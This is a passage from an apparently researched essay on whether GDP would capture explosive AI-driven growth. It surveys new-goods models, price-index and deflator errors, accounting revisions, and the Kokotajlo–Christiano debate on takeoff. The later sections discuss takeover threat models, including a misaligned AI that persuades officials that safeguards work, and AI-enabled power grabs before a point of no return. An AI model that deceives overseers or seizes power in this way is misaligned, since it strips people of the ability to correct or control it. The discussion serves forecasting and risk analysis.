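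The example shows that GDP growth can return to ordinary rates while the output of some goods is still exploding. It is weaker evidence that GDP would miss an explosion, because its GDP grows 30% a year for 16 years before slowing down, which the official figures would show.

The slowdown also depends on how quickly people tire of good 1. If utility from good 1 is logarithmic, its share of spending stays at 1/67, so faster growth in good 1 still raises GDP growth. If good 1 grew about 2,000% a year, GDP would grow 30% a year again. If good 1 could provide only a limited amount of utility, as food does in the first example, its share would fall to zero, and so would GDP growth, however fast good 1 grew.

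### Goods that become free one after another

Both examples include a good whose output grows slowly or not at all. In another of Trammell's models, every good eventually becomes available in unlimited quantities, yet measured growth still stays constant. He compares these goods to books. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

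The model has an endless series of goods that become free one after another. A good that will become free in i units of time has a price of i. Consuming x units of a good gives utility of 1 − e^(−x), which can never exceed 1, and everyone has a budget of ¼. People do best by buying only goods that will become free within one unit of time. They buy −ln(i) units of each, because the marginal utility of the last unit then equals its price.

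| Time until free (also the price) | Quantity bought | Spending | Growth rate of quantity | Spending × growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.095 | 10.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.347 | 2.9 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.230 | 4.3 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.046 | 21.7 | 1 |

The quantities of the newest goods, which start from almost nothing, and of goods that are nearly free both grow quickly, but people spend little on either. Most spending goes to goods in the middle, which grow more slowly. Spending times growth is 1 for every good, and dividing by the total budget of ¼ gives GDP growth of 4, or 400%, per unit of time. That rate never changes, even though the output of each good goes to infinity at its scheduled time.

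The 400% has no meaning by itself because the unit of time is arbitrary. If the unit is 200 years, GDP grows 2% a year. Trammell tentatively suggests that something like this explains why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since population growth stopped being the main source of world growth. He cites research by the economist James Bessen showing that several kinds of goods took up a growing share of GDP as they became more plentiful, then a shrinking share once people had nearly enough of them.

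*Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2024) presents a related model, in which an economy introduces a constant number of new goods in each period. Its measured GDP can keep growing even if the quantity, quality and variety of its output do not grow exponentially. Steady GDP growth is therefore compatible with very different kinds of technical progress, though neither model proves that the real economy works this way.

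Growth in the model is constant only because goods become free at a constant pace. If full automation made goods become free, and new ones arrive, ten times as fast, measured growth would also be ten times as fast. The model therefore explains how GDP could grow steadily while the output of individual goods explodes, but growth stays slow only if automation doesn't speed up the arrival of new goods.

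### Two similar arguments

When economists say that GDP mismeasures new goods, they usually mean that it leaves out part of a new product's benefit, as in the earlier example of gas lighting replacing candles. In Trammell's two-good example, good 2 arrives at a price just above what people would pay for it, so there is no initial benefit to leave out. A perfect survey of what people would pay for new products would solve the usual problem, but GDP growth in this example would still drop to 1.5%.

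Machines can make everything in Trammell's examples, including the slow-growing new good, so the argument also avoids the dispute over the usual claim that tasks only humans can do will hold growth back. In Jones and Tonetti's version of that claim, "weak links" limit growth while some tasks still need people. A common reply is that no such task seems both important enough and hard enough to replace. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly suspect that people who expect a strong preference for human-made products have not taken seriously how flexibly advanced AI could replace human workers.

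Statistics on steel, housing or electricity output might show whether human tasks or new goods were keeping GDP growth slow, as long as people still wanted more of those things. If human tasks were the bottleneck, output of many familiar goods could remain limited because producing them would still require people. If new goods were responsible, output of everything people buy today could explode while GDP grew slowly.

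### Why past correlations don't settle the question

Real GDP has usually matched common-sense judgments about who is better off. People in rich countries live better than people in poor ones, and most people would rather live through a boom than a recession. Trammell accepts these correlations but argues that they are little help in judging which of two possible futures is better.

He imagines a series of inventions in which output of each new good grows more slowly than output of the last. Food output grows 5% a year, string quartets 5/2%, haircuts 5/3%, and so on. If people invent n goods, long-run GDP growth falls to (5/n)%. GDP would grow 1% a year in a world with five goods and 5% in a world with one, though people in the five-good world would be better off.

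The familiar correlations between GDP and living standards would still hold in the five-good world. Countries with higher GDP would have more of each good. Both would rise over the centuries, and both would fall if bad weather cut all output by 10%. Someone could compare GDP with living standards in every country and every decade without discovering that a path with faster growth would have been worse. The historical record therefore supports using GDP for ordinary comparisons, but gives much less support for using it to compare technological paths that nobody has followed.

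### Would new goods grow slowly?

The examples assume that output of later goods grows slowly, but output of many recent inventions has grown quickly. Trammell acknowledges that semiconductor output has grown far faster than the number of musical performances. He gives two reasons why a wider range of goods could still slow growth.

One way new goods could keep growth slow is by dividing researchers' efforts. If a fixed number of researchers improve one good by 5% a year, the same researchers spread over ten goods might improve each by only 0.5%. Some growth models use this mechanism to explain why growth has not accelerated even though the number of researchers has risen greatly. However, full automation would remove the fixed limit on researchers. If the number of AI researchers rose a hundredfold while the number of goods rose tenfold, each good would get ten times as much research.

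The other reason, learning by doing, seems less convincing. The argument is that firms produce expensive new goods in small quantities, so they may gain experience more slowly than producers of established goods. But learning curves usually relate costs to cumulative output, with each doubling cutting costs by a similar percentage. A new product can double its cumulative output much sooner than an old one, which should make its productivity grow faster.

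Karthik Tadepalli, commenting on the 2025 post, suggested that the answer depends on whether the new goods mostly require labour or machines. In his view, technology tends to replace labour in producing existing goods, while new goods, such as many services, initially need a lot of labour. If AI's new products mostly needed machines, he would not expect their productivity to stagnate. Trammell replied that GDP growth could stay slow without slow growth in new goods, which isn't strictly necessary, since growth accelerates in every good in his model of goods becoming free. But that model depends on new goods arriving at a steady pace, which is also uncertain once machines do the inventing.

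### Riedel's reply

Riedel argued that the example was "still basically Baumol", because spending moves towards a slow-growing good. He thought the surprising result comes from the shape of the utility function and has little to do with automation or with whether a good is new. To show this, he changed the model so that people can make good 2 from the start. At first they don't want any, because good 1 is more valuable. Once they have enough of good 1, they start buying good 2, and GDP growth eventually falls towards the growth rate of good 2's productivity.

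In Riedel's version, automation just makes productivity grow faster. Suppose productivity grows 2% a year for good 1 and 0.1% for good 2, and automation multiplies both rates by ten. GDP growth could then rise to 20% but would eventually fall to 1%, below the original 2%. If good 2's productivity had been growing 0.5% a year, GDP growth would eventually fall to 5%. GDP growth ends up below its original rate only if automation multiplies productivity growth by less than the ratio of good 1's original productivity growth rate to good 2's.

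The date when people have enough of good 1 depends on their tastes, and Riedel saw no particular reason for it to coincide with automation. He therefore thought past growth was a reasonable guide to what would happen after productivity rose. Studying what people want would reduce the uncertainty more than guessing which products AI might invent.

Trammell agreed that if good 2 had always been possible, his example was the Baumol effect. But he didn't think it would be a coincidence for new goods to arrive with automation, because the technology that automates production could also introduce them. People's wants could also shift towards slow-growing goods later, at any point as the economy grows. An economy that grows 30% a year is about 700 times as large after 25 years.

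Riedel answered that automation normally means producing something people could already make, but more cheaply. He struggled to think of a good that would be impossible without full automation even if people had unlimited time to develop it. His best example was human paintings of an otherwise fully automated economy. Trammell accepted the point about terminology and added "new goods" to the title of his post. In the end, they disagreed mainly about how likely new goods were to slow growth, and Trammell said his post was meant to show only that it was possible.

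Riedel's version seems to make the necessary assumptions clearer. Slow growth requires people to become almost satisfied with goods that machines can multiply quickly, while still wanting something that machines can't. Economic theory doesn't rule this out, but calling the second good "new" doesn't make it more likely. But Trammell has a good reply to the claim that history is a guide, which is that nobody has observed what people buy when they are 700 times richer than today's average person.

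### Robots that copy themselves

Trammell also makes a strong case for the opposite outcome. Suppose K robots can make everything, including more robots, and each could build A robots in a year. Potential output is then A × K. If people invest a share s of it, they add s × A × K robots each year, so the number of robots grows at an annual rate of s × A. Even without better technology, output would grow exponentially. If each robot also became more productive, growth would accelerate.

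Trammell estimates how large A could become by looking at how fast animals reproduce. An octopus can produce about 250,000 offspring in a year, so intelligent machines that multiply that quickly seem physically possible. He thinks robots could eventually multiply even faster, because they could use long supply chains with specialised factories, while each octopus egg has to build a whole octopus by itself.

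At a saving rate of 20%, the robot population would multiply about 50,000-fold in a year. Trammell describes growth of this kind as six or seven orders of magnitude faster than today's. Output would double about every 23 days instead of every 23 years.

Such growth could not last long on Earth. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Earth receives roughly a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use. If energy use rose in proportion to output, robots doubling every 23 days would need all of that sunlight within about eight months. Trammell counts a peak growth rate only if it lasts long enough for output to rise about tenfold, which would take 11 weeks. Annual GDP data might therefore show the whole episode as a single very large figure.

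He also argues that robots could speed up future economic history. If they did everything a hundred times as fast as people, the inventions and reforms of the next thousand years could arrive within ten. But some research has to happen in sequence. Trammell pointed out to Epoch AI that adding engineers to an assembly line speeds up improvements, but even an infinite number of them could achieve only so much in five minutes. Machines might change which goods people invent as well as how soon they invent them.

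Neither argument removes the original problem, because more robots produce proportionally more GDP only if people keep wanting goods that robots can multiply. Homothetic preferences guarantee this, but people's actual preferences could shift spending towards goods that robots produce more slowly or more quickly. Trammell still finds the robot argument strong enough to treat extremely fast growth as his central case after full automation.

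### Trammell's estimates

Trammell puts the chance that real GDP growth never exceeds ten times its current rate, roughly the 30% threshold, at about one half. He calculates it as

⅓ + ¼ × ⅔ = ½

The first third is the chance that a good in fixed supply permanently limits growth before it has risen more than tenfold. His examples include natural resources, beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets, aspects of governance and "the human touch". Some of these would limit GDP only because people value them. A ban on renting out beaches or selling artefacts would remove them from GDP and let growth explode again, but it would leave people worse off.

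He puts the chance that this doesn't happen at two-thirds. If it doesn't, he gives a one-in-four chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate. The middle half of his distribution runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate, which is too wide to be much use as a forecast.

These are the judgements of one researcher, Trammell, who says he is better at generating ideas than at weighing them. His even odds are also for peak growth at any time, while Erdil and Besiroglu's odds cover only this century.

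New goods account for less of Trammell's scepticism than his examples might suggest. By his numbers, the chance that GDP growth stays below 30% without a permanent bottleneck is ¼ × ⅔, or one sixth, and that presumably includes other obstacles, such as slow adoption and regulation. On the same numbers, a permanently scarce good is at least twice as likely as new goods to keep growth that low. In 2025 he also wrote that he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the boost from automation.

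## What production do the national accounts leave out?

In Trammell's examples, statisticians record every price and quantity correctly. In practice, they miss some production because nobody pays for it, and they mismeasure some of the rest because products change faster than price indexes do. Such errors could also hide explosive growth, but only if they were enormous.

### How large the error would have to be

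Suppose true real growth is 30% and the published figure is 5%. The published price index must then rise too fast by a factor of 1.30 ÷ 1.05 = 1.238, or about 24% a year. If nominal GDP grew 7%, for example, statisticians would report inflation of 1.9% in a year when prices really fell 17.7%.

The error could instead come from production that the accounts omit altogether. For total output to grow 30% a year while recorded output grows 5%, omitted production that starts at zero must reach a quarter of the previous year's GDP within twelve months. After five years, it would be nearly twice as large as recorded output.

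### Free digital goods

GDP values goods at their prices, so a free search engine or encyclopedia adds nothing to consumer spending. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) proposed extending GDP to include the benefits of new and free goods. Their main example is Facebook, which they valued by offering people money to stop using it.

The researchers recruited 2,885 American Facebook users in 2016 and 2017 and gave each of them one choice between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a payment. The payment was picked at random from twelve amounts between $1 and $1,000. To encourage honest answers, the researchers carried out the choice of one participant in every 200 and monitored whether those who took the money stayed off the site. They estimated that the median user would give up Facebook for $42.17 a month (95% confidence interval $32.53 to $54.47),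 or about $506 a year.

The simpler of their two methods adds $506 for each of 202 million American Facebook users to nominal GDP in 2017, a total of $102 billion, or 0.5% of GDP. It adds nothing in 2003, before Facebook existed. This raises real growth over the fourteen years from 28.82% to 29.50%, an increase of about 0.05 percentage points a year.

Their other method uses a reservation price, the price at which nobody would want the good. Economists can treat a new good as if it had always been on sale at that price, so its arrival counts as a price cut. With a reservation price of $2,152 a year, Facebook adds 0.11 points a year. That estimate is fragile, because more than a fifth of the participants refused even $1,000 a month. When the researchers kept the most extreme offers in their regression, the reservation price rose to $8,126 and Facebook's contribution more than tripled.

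They also asked 213 students at a Dutch university how much they would want to be paid to have their smartphone cameras taped over for a month. The median was about €68, while manufacturers were paying $20 to $35 for the cameras themselves. The paper's abstract puts the effect on growth at 0.63 points a year, but its detailed calculation gives 0.21. That calculation mistakenly counts four months in each quarter, and correcting this would lower the figure to about 0.16.

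These surveys show that people value some free goods highly, but the surveys measure value differently from GDP. GDP counts tap water at its price, which is far less than anyone would demand to give it up for a month. If statisticians added survey values only for free goods, a social network could look more important than water. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest extending the method to ordinary goods, which would fix the inconsistency but produce a total very different from GDP.

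Even if the surveys' valuations are right, free goods have been too small to matter for a 30% threshold. For the accounts to report 5% growth when true growth was 30%, nearly 50 new services as valuable as Facebook would all have to appear in the first year.

### Work that households do for themselves

GDP also leaves out most unpaid work at home, such as cooking and childcare. BEA publishes an estimate of it in a satellite account, a set of figures that extends the national accounts without changing the official total. Paul Schreyer, the chief statistician of the OECD, has suggested that free digital goods belong there too. In his view, people who spend an evening on a social network produce their own entertainment, using their time, their phone and the free service.

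The valuation then depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to an hour of users' time. The average Facebook user spends about 240 hours a year on the site. At $20 an hour, that time is worth nearly $970 billion across all American users, more than nine times the survey's figure.

Moving work between the market and the home can change GDP even if people get exactly the same services. Suppose a household buys a $10,000 robot that cooks and cleans for five years, work that would otherwise cost $20,000 a year. GDP includes the purchase but none of the cooking or cleaning. If a company bought the robot and sold its services at the old price, GDP would include the robot as investment and another $20,000 every year. Competition would probably push that price down towards the cost of the robot, but the cleaning would still count as real output. (The accounts make an exception for housing, where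 statisticians estimate the rent that homeowners would otherwise pay.)

This gap could matter much more than free websites if robots became good at household work and most families owned one. But factories would still have to make the robots, and GDP includes those sales. GDP would therefore probably show a boom that put a valuable new robot into every home within a few years.

### Products that enter the price index late

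Many price indexes use matched models, in which statisticians compare the price of the same product in two periods. A new product has no earlier price, so it affects the index only from its second appearance. If a device launches at $1,000 and costs $300 by the time it enters the index, the index misses that $700 fall.

Statisticians can also adjust for quality with a hedonic model, which estimates how much buyers pay for each characteristic, such as memory or screen size. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) did not start doing this for smartphones until January 2018, about a decade after the first iPhone, although its British counterpart had started in 2011. Before these adjustments, output could appear to fall when a phone replaced a $200 camera at no extra charge, because people stopped buying cameras.

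The error in real GDP depends on the good's spending share. The table shows how far the price of a group of goods would have to fall in a year, without the price index recording any change, for 30% growth to be measured as 5%. It assumes that the group's spending share stays constant and that statisticians link one year's Fisher index to the next.

| Spending share of the goods | Price fall that the index must miss |
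|---|---|
| 2% | 26-fold |
| 10% | 5-fold |
| 50% | 1.5-fold |

Small sectors affect measured growth less when the index is chained over shorter periods. With quarterly links, goods that make up 2% of spending would have to become about a thousand times cheaper within the year for errors in measuring them to hide an explosion. But modest errors across half the economy could hide one.

### Deflating AI services

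Real output of AI services is hard to measure because the price of a given capability can fall severalfold in a year. Suppose customers spend $100 million on AI in one year and $200 million in the next, while the price of a task of fixed difficulty and quality falls from $1 to 10 cents. They buy 100 million tasks in the first year and 2 billion in the second, so real output rises twentyfold. The national accounts would record that increase only if the deflator captured the full fall in price. If it captured none of the fall, they would record a doubling.

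| Price fall in the deflator | Recorded growth in quantity |
|---|---|
| None | 2 times |
| 58% | 4.8 times |
| 90% (the true fall) | 20 times |

If companies mostly released better models at the old price and left the prices of old models alone, a matched-model index would record no price change, even though customers got more for their money. Similarly, according to *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), the official producer price index understated the fall in microprocessor prices once manufacturers stopped cutting the posted prices of existing chips.

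Prices per token, the small unit of text by which AI companies usually charge, can overstate how much cheaper AI work has become. If the price per token falls by 90% but a new model uses four times as many tokens per task, the cost of the task falls by only 60%. A good deflator would track the cost of completed work of comparable quality, weight different kinds of work by spending, and update the weights several times a year.

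Most research instead tracks the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score on a benchmark. This works for a customer who needs only last year's capability and switches supplier immediately, but many customers pay for the newest model. *The Price of Intelligence* argues that a deflator has to cover the whole range of quality and allow for uncertainty about how to measure it. The BLS has some experience with the problem, since its researchers built hedonic models of cloud computing prices in 2023, but only to explore what the agency might do later.

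Estimates of how fast AI prices have fallen differ widely. A 2025 OECD index, which covers several kinds of AI and adjusts for the characteristics of models, fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 58% a year. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) uses prices at fixed performance together with estimates of algorithmic progress, and its results imply a fall of about 90% a year. Over the OECD's 22 months, AI would become five times cheaper at the first rate and about 65 times cheaper at the second.

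Exame's *O PIB da IA* (2026), an article in Portuguese, gives the yearly figures behind the second estimate. American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, while quality-adjusted output grew 2,290% in 2024 and 2,271% in 2025. If prices had fallen only as fast as in the OECD's figures, the same spending would imply output growth of just under 500% a year.

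Even the higher figure would have added little to GDP growth, because the sector's spending was only about 0.3% of American GDP in 2024 and 0.7% in 2025. If all of the sector's output were final, chaining it into GDP would have added about 1.7 points to growth in 2025 with quarterly links, or 3.8 points with annual ones. These are upper limits, because businesses buy a large part of AI services as intermediate inputs.

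When a business is the customer, an error in the deflator mostly moves measured growth from one industry to another. Suppose a bank buys AI services and statisticians overstate their price. The statisticians will understate the AI company's real output, but they will also understate the bank's real inputs by the same amount, which raises the bank's measured real value added. The two errors cancel in GDP as long as the bank's output is measured correctly. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, note that such errors end up in each industry's measured total factor productivity (TFP). The effects of AI on TFP could therefore appear in the wrong industry.

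### Know-how and the productivity J-curve

When a company adopts a new technology, its staff may spend months redesigning their work and learning new skills. The results last for years, as a new machine would, but the national accounts mostly do not count them as investment. Recorded productivity can therefore fall at first and rise later, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve.

Suppose a company's 100 workers make and sell $10 million of goods a year. In the first year, ten of them stop making goods and reorganise the business around AI, and sales fall to $9 million. The accounts show a 10% drop in output per worker, although the company has produced know-how that cost about $1 million in wages. By the third year, all 100 workers are making goods again, and better methods have raised sales to $12 million. Recorded output has risen by a third since the first year, but the rise would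 have been 20% if the know-how had counted as output. TFP also looks too high in the third year, because the accounts omit the know-how from the company's capital.

For the whole economy, the error in growth is approximately

unmeasured investment's share of output × (its growth rate − the growth rate of measured output)

If unmeasured investment is 5% of output and grows 30% while the rest grows 3%, true growth is about 1.35 percentage points above the recorded rate. The error disappears when both grow at the same rate, however much investment the accounts miss, and it changes sign when unmeasured investment grows more slowly than the rest.

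For output to grow 30% while the accounts recorded only 5%, unmeasured investment that started at 5% of output would have to grow sixfold in a year, reaching 23% of output. If companies moved existing workers into it on that scale, the output they sell would fall sharply, and that fall would be visible. The J-curve could plausibly delay the appearance of an acceleration in the figures by some years, but it could do so for longer only if companies kept increasing their unmeasured investment faster than everything else.

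In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) consider delays of this general kind a better explanation for weak productivity growth during rapid progress in AI than a failure by statisticians to record the benefits.

### What the revised accounting rules change

Countries compile their accounts according to the System of National Accounts (SNA), an international standard that the UN Statistical Commission last revised in March 2025. The main change for AI is that the new rules count data as a fixed asset if a company produces it and uses it for more than a year, as Singh (2025) explains in slides on the revision. The older rules did not treat the information itself as something the company had produced.

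Suppose a retailer's employees spend $10 million worth of time collecting and organising customer records. The national accounts used to treat this as part of the cost of running the shops. They now count the records as $10 million of investment, which makes GDP $10 million higher. Data that a company makes for its own use has no sale price, so statisticians generally value it at its production cost. If AI made the same records a hundred times more useful at the same cost, the investment would still be recorded as $10 million.

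Counting companies' own data as investment makes little difference to past growth. *Toward Economics Statistics On*, a BEA article with experimental estimates, finds that it raises average American growth between 2002 and 2024 by 0.07 percentage points a year.

For AI, the revision mostly makes investment easier to see. AI systems are still counted as computer software, but countries can show them separately within that category, according to Strassner in *AI Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts*. Forecasters could use a separate line to see how much companies invest in AI, but it would not change GDP.

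The United States did not have such a line in February 2026, when Highfill and Samuels wrote. They list several obstacles: companies often give AI away or bundle it with other products, it is hard to tell which industries produce it, and there is no settled way to measure its price at constant quality. In June, BEA's director, Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year.

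Computers give some idea of how long it can take to repair the accounts fully. Economists took about 13 years after Solow's 1987 remark to agree that information technology had contributed substantially to American growth. In the meantime, BEA adopted chain-weighting in 1996 and began to count software as investment in 1999, while the BLS expanded its use of hedonic prices. That delay would be far too long in an economy growing 30% a year, because output would multiply about thirtyfold over the same period.

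### Korinek's two islands

A deeper objection is that GDP treats humans as the only consumers, so most of what AI systems use counts as an intermediate input, apart from hardware, which counts as investment. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of a draft of Davidson's report, Korinek responded to the forecast of explosive growth by asking "growth in what?" If AI systems drove up the price of energy, real human GDP might even fall. In one of Korinek's central scenarios, AI takes off while human GDP stagnates.

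In one thought experiment, humans live on one island and AIs on another. The humans sell oil to the AIs and buy services from them. The AIs' technology improves so fast that their GDP almost doubles every year. Humans enjoy the services, but human GDP rises only modestly because the services are a small part of what humans consume and their energy gets more expensive. This can go on indefinitely.

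If AI services were 5% of human consumption and their quantity doubled in a year, real consumption measured with a Fisher index would rise by a little under 4%, before any loss from higher energy prices. But GDP excludes imports, so the human island's GDP would barely change if its people kept producing the same oil and other goods.

The example depends on humans keeping accounts for only one island. Real data centres are in countries and belong to companies there, so their sales to final users are part of those countries' GDP. If the AI island belonged to the United States, its exports would raise American GDP. Gross world product would include both islands, provided that somebody collected the figures for the AI island.

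Investment is even harder to keep out of GDP. Suppose the owners of AI systems spend their profits on more data centres, power stations and robots. These count as final goods even if only AI systems use them. If AI investment starts at 1 and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy starts at 100 and grows 3% a year, total growth at constant prices reaches 24% in the sixth year and 37% in the seventh. An AI economy that grows by building things would push GDP growth past the 30% threshold even if human consumption hardly changed.

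The objection is stronger for AI activity that never leads to a sale or a durable asset. In the accounts, companies can invest and use up inputs, but only households, governments and non-profit organisations can consume. If AI systems controlled a company and spent its resources on computation for their own purposes, the accounts would treat the electricity as an intermediate input and record no consumption. The AI systems could also get twice as much from the same hardware each year through better algorithms, but statisticians would record the cost of developing the software, which might not rise.

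So Korinek's scenario seems to need growth that comes mainly from software, with most of the benefits staying inside the AI sector. Growth mainly from software is plausible, because *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) attributes more of the recent growth in AI output to algorithms than to new data centres or better chips. But the companies that own today's AI systems want to sell their services, and they are building a lot of hardware.

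Korinek and McKelvey's "AI GDP" treats the American AI sector as a single economy that trades with the rest of the country. They estimate that it was about $250 billion in 2025 and growing roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. They want statistical agencies to develop satellite accounts along these lines.

### Would statisticians miss an explosion?

The productivity slowdown after 2004 is the best test for large measurement errors. American labour productivity grew 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016, and several writers suspected that the statistics were missing the benefits of smartphones and the internet. In 2017 the economist Chad Syverson found that those benefits were too small to account for the output lost to the slowdown.

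A rough comparison shows why mismeasurement was not the main cause of the productivity slowdown. Without the slowdown, output per hour would have been about 19% higher by 2016. Facebook's value to its users in the GDP-B survey was 0.5% of GDP, so the internet would have had to supply nearly 40 benefits of that size to make up the difference. Measurement errors would also have had to grow after 2004, since a constant error doesn't change the growth rate. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, earlier statistics surely missed many benefits of new technology too. They cite three other studies that used different methods and reached the same conclusion.

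Erdil and Besiroglu think measurement errors are unlikely to be large and systematic enough to hide explosive growth caused by AI. Their evidence includes research on GDP revisions, which finds that first estimates in rich countries are not consistently higher or lower than later ones. They also cite an estimate that including free online content would have raised American growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. And they expect statistical agencies to adapt as their budgets grow with the economy and the technology for collecting data improves.

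Research on revisions shows that early estimates predict later ones well, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because both may use price indexes with the same bias. Erdil and Besiroglu make the better and more general argument that a forecaster who expects GDP to miss an explosion has to predict both a huge error in a known direction and a failure by competent statisticians to correct it. They acknowledge that agencies can be slow to include new products and may collect data too rarely to capture a short burst of growth. But they think uncertainty about errors should mostly widen a forecast in both directions, since official figures could also overstate growth.

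Past errors might be a poor guide if they grow in proportion to the speed of change. Nordhaus's corrections for new products imply that conventional figures captured about a half to two-thirds of the growth rate of American real wages. If statisticians missed the same proportion of a 30% boom, they would report growth of about 14% to 20%. That would fall short of a 30% threshold and might settle a bet the wrong way, but it would still be clearly above normal growth.

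## Would GDP accelerate before or after the events that matter?

Even if statisticians measured a boom perfectly, their figures might come too late to be useful. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that forecasters should care most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thought there was a good chance this point would come years before growth in gross world product increased, although it could come at the same time or years later.

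### Two effects with one cause

Better AI could both speed up economic growth and bring about a point of no return. Each effect requires particular capabilities and follows them after some delay, so the two will come at different times unless both the capabilities and the delays happen to match. Kokotajlo compares using growth trends to predict AI with using global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

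This reasoning suggests that the events could be years apart, but it doesn't establish which would come first. Kokotajlo therefore lists ways the point of no return could come first. One depends on cost, since new AI capabilities tend to appear in very expensive systems. He imagines a system that costs $1 million a day to run and is clever enough to be the real power behind a political faction. A government could afford one such system at $365 million a year. A million of them would cost $365 trillion a year, about three times world output in 2025, so they could not do much of the world's work until they became cheaper.

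Political and military change can also be faster than economic change. To speed up the world economy, companies would have to design and test new products, build factories and compete with established firms. Hernán Cortés, by contrast, conquered Mexico in two years. An AI system with goals its developers never intended might not even have to seize power, because it could persuade officials that existing safeguards worked and that critics were worrying too much. Many respected people would probably be saying the same thing anyway.

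Some of his other scenarios involve AI with no goals of its own. A company that dismissed the risks could use AI to win the public argument about them. Persuasive AI could damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on rules. Rival powers could keep their best systems secret instead of selling them. Research could also move so fast that laboratories would build several more powerful successors to an invention before it had spread widely enough to raise growth.

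A long list makes it more likely that at least one scenario will happen, but Kokotajlo gives no probabilities, and the scenarios are not independent. Several require AI to become good at politics, war or research before it becomes cheap and reliable enough for ordinary work. If it doesn't, much of the list is ruled out at once.

### Warnings that output would miss

Kokotajlo also objects to measuring takeoff speed by the order of doublings, as Christiano does. He would call a takeoff slow if, before the point of no return, people saw smaller failures they could learn from, many were worried, several projects were competing, their AI systems differed, and the world was visibly changing fast. Two of his scenarios show how these criteria could conflict with the doubling test.

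In one scenario, weaker AI products make large profits and alarm the public for years, but take several more years to spread through the world economy. Meanwhile, a more powerful system passes the point of no return. World economic growth later jumps from 3% to 300% without a period near 30%. The doubling test classifies this as a fast takeoff, even though people had plenty of warning.

In the other, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. At $20 million for a 2,000-hour working year, the system replaces few workers, but it is clever enough to defeat its opponents quickly. Its cost and the remaining restrictions then slow its effect on the economy, and output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff counts as slow under the doubling test, even though the decisive events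 were over before growth rose.

Kokotajlo admits that his definition lacks precise criteria, but he would rather refine a vague definition of the right thing than use an exact definition of the wrong one. This preference is reasonable for planning but less so for a bet, because two people could disagree for years about whether a point of no return had passed.

### The European conquests

By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans from ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Kokotajlo thinks that by then people elsewhere could do little to stop Europeans from dominating the world. Yet the GWP series he used was still roughly on its ancient trend in 1700, and growth didn't pick up much until around 1850.

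Christiano replied that growth was already unusual by then. Britain's population had roughly doubled between 1000 and 1500, growing about 0.14% a year. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold from 5000 BCE to 1000 CE, compared with about 50-fold in the usual estimates. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries was a better measure than GWP, and accepted that the episode supported his case less than he had thought.

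The English figures partly support both views. Crafts and Mills date the first lasting rise in the growth of GDP per person to 1663, well before GWP shows any clear change. But Cortés had conquered Mexico by 1521. Watching the leading economy's output might have given some warning of Britain's later conquests in India, but not of the Spanish conquests in the Americas. Smallpox and local allies did much to defeat the Aztecs, so the episode is weak evidence of what a technological lead can achieve alone.

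### Why output might move first

Christiano expects weaker AI systems to transform the economy before anyone builds one powerful enough to take over the world. He argues that if investors would pay for such a system, they would probably have paid somewhat less for a slightly weaker one months earlier and made large profits from it. Kokotajlo later reviewed his own post, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, on LessWrong and reported that Christiano remained unconvinced. Christiano had given examples of AI products that have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies and that companies could sell widely before substantially better versions existed.

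There are also many more ways to be economically useful than to take over the world, so the useful ones might come first. Kokotajlo answers that a few useful products are not enough to accelerate growth. If growth accelerates only after machines have taken over 30% of the tasks that people do, he thinks those tasks could plausibly already include the ones needed for at least one route to a point of no return.

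The size of the world economy supports Kokotajlo's answer. Raising world growth by three percentage points would take about $3.5 trillion of extra output in the first year, at 2025 market exchange rates. An AI industry with $100 billion of annual sales would be a huge commercial success, but that is less than 0.1% of gross world product (GWP). Christiano could therefore be right that weaker AI will earn a lot of money first, and Kokotajlo could still be right that GWP will barely change.

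Christiano has become less confident about the order of the doublings. In what is evidently his reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Nearly all the increase came from scenarios close to the boundary, where the four-year doubling narrowly fails to finish in time. He put the chance of a sudden leap in capabilities below 10%.

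He still leaned slightly towards a slow takeoff, mainly because people and AI systems can be more productive together than separately. If AI could do short tasks but not long projects, people could plan the projects and leave the short tasks to AI, and output would rise before AI could replace people. He thought this mechanism alone had perhaps a 30% chance of making takeoff clearly slow. One commenter replied that this complementarity would be small enough for forecasters to ignore.

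### What could delay growth

Regulation could keep capable AI out of much of the economy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose scenario Kokotajlo added to the LessWrong version, expects legal barriers to limit AI's economic effects until it becomes powerful enough to get around them. He gives the example of vaccines. Researchers can design one in a day, but companies may need years to get permission to sell it. If approval takes three years, cutting the design time from a day to an hour shortens the process by less than 0.1%.

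Christiano replied that AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots, computer chips and mining equipment. Some governments might block these improvements, but he thought it unlikely that all would. His argument seems stronger for world output than for any single country, although an early boom in a few permissive countries would take time to raise the world total.

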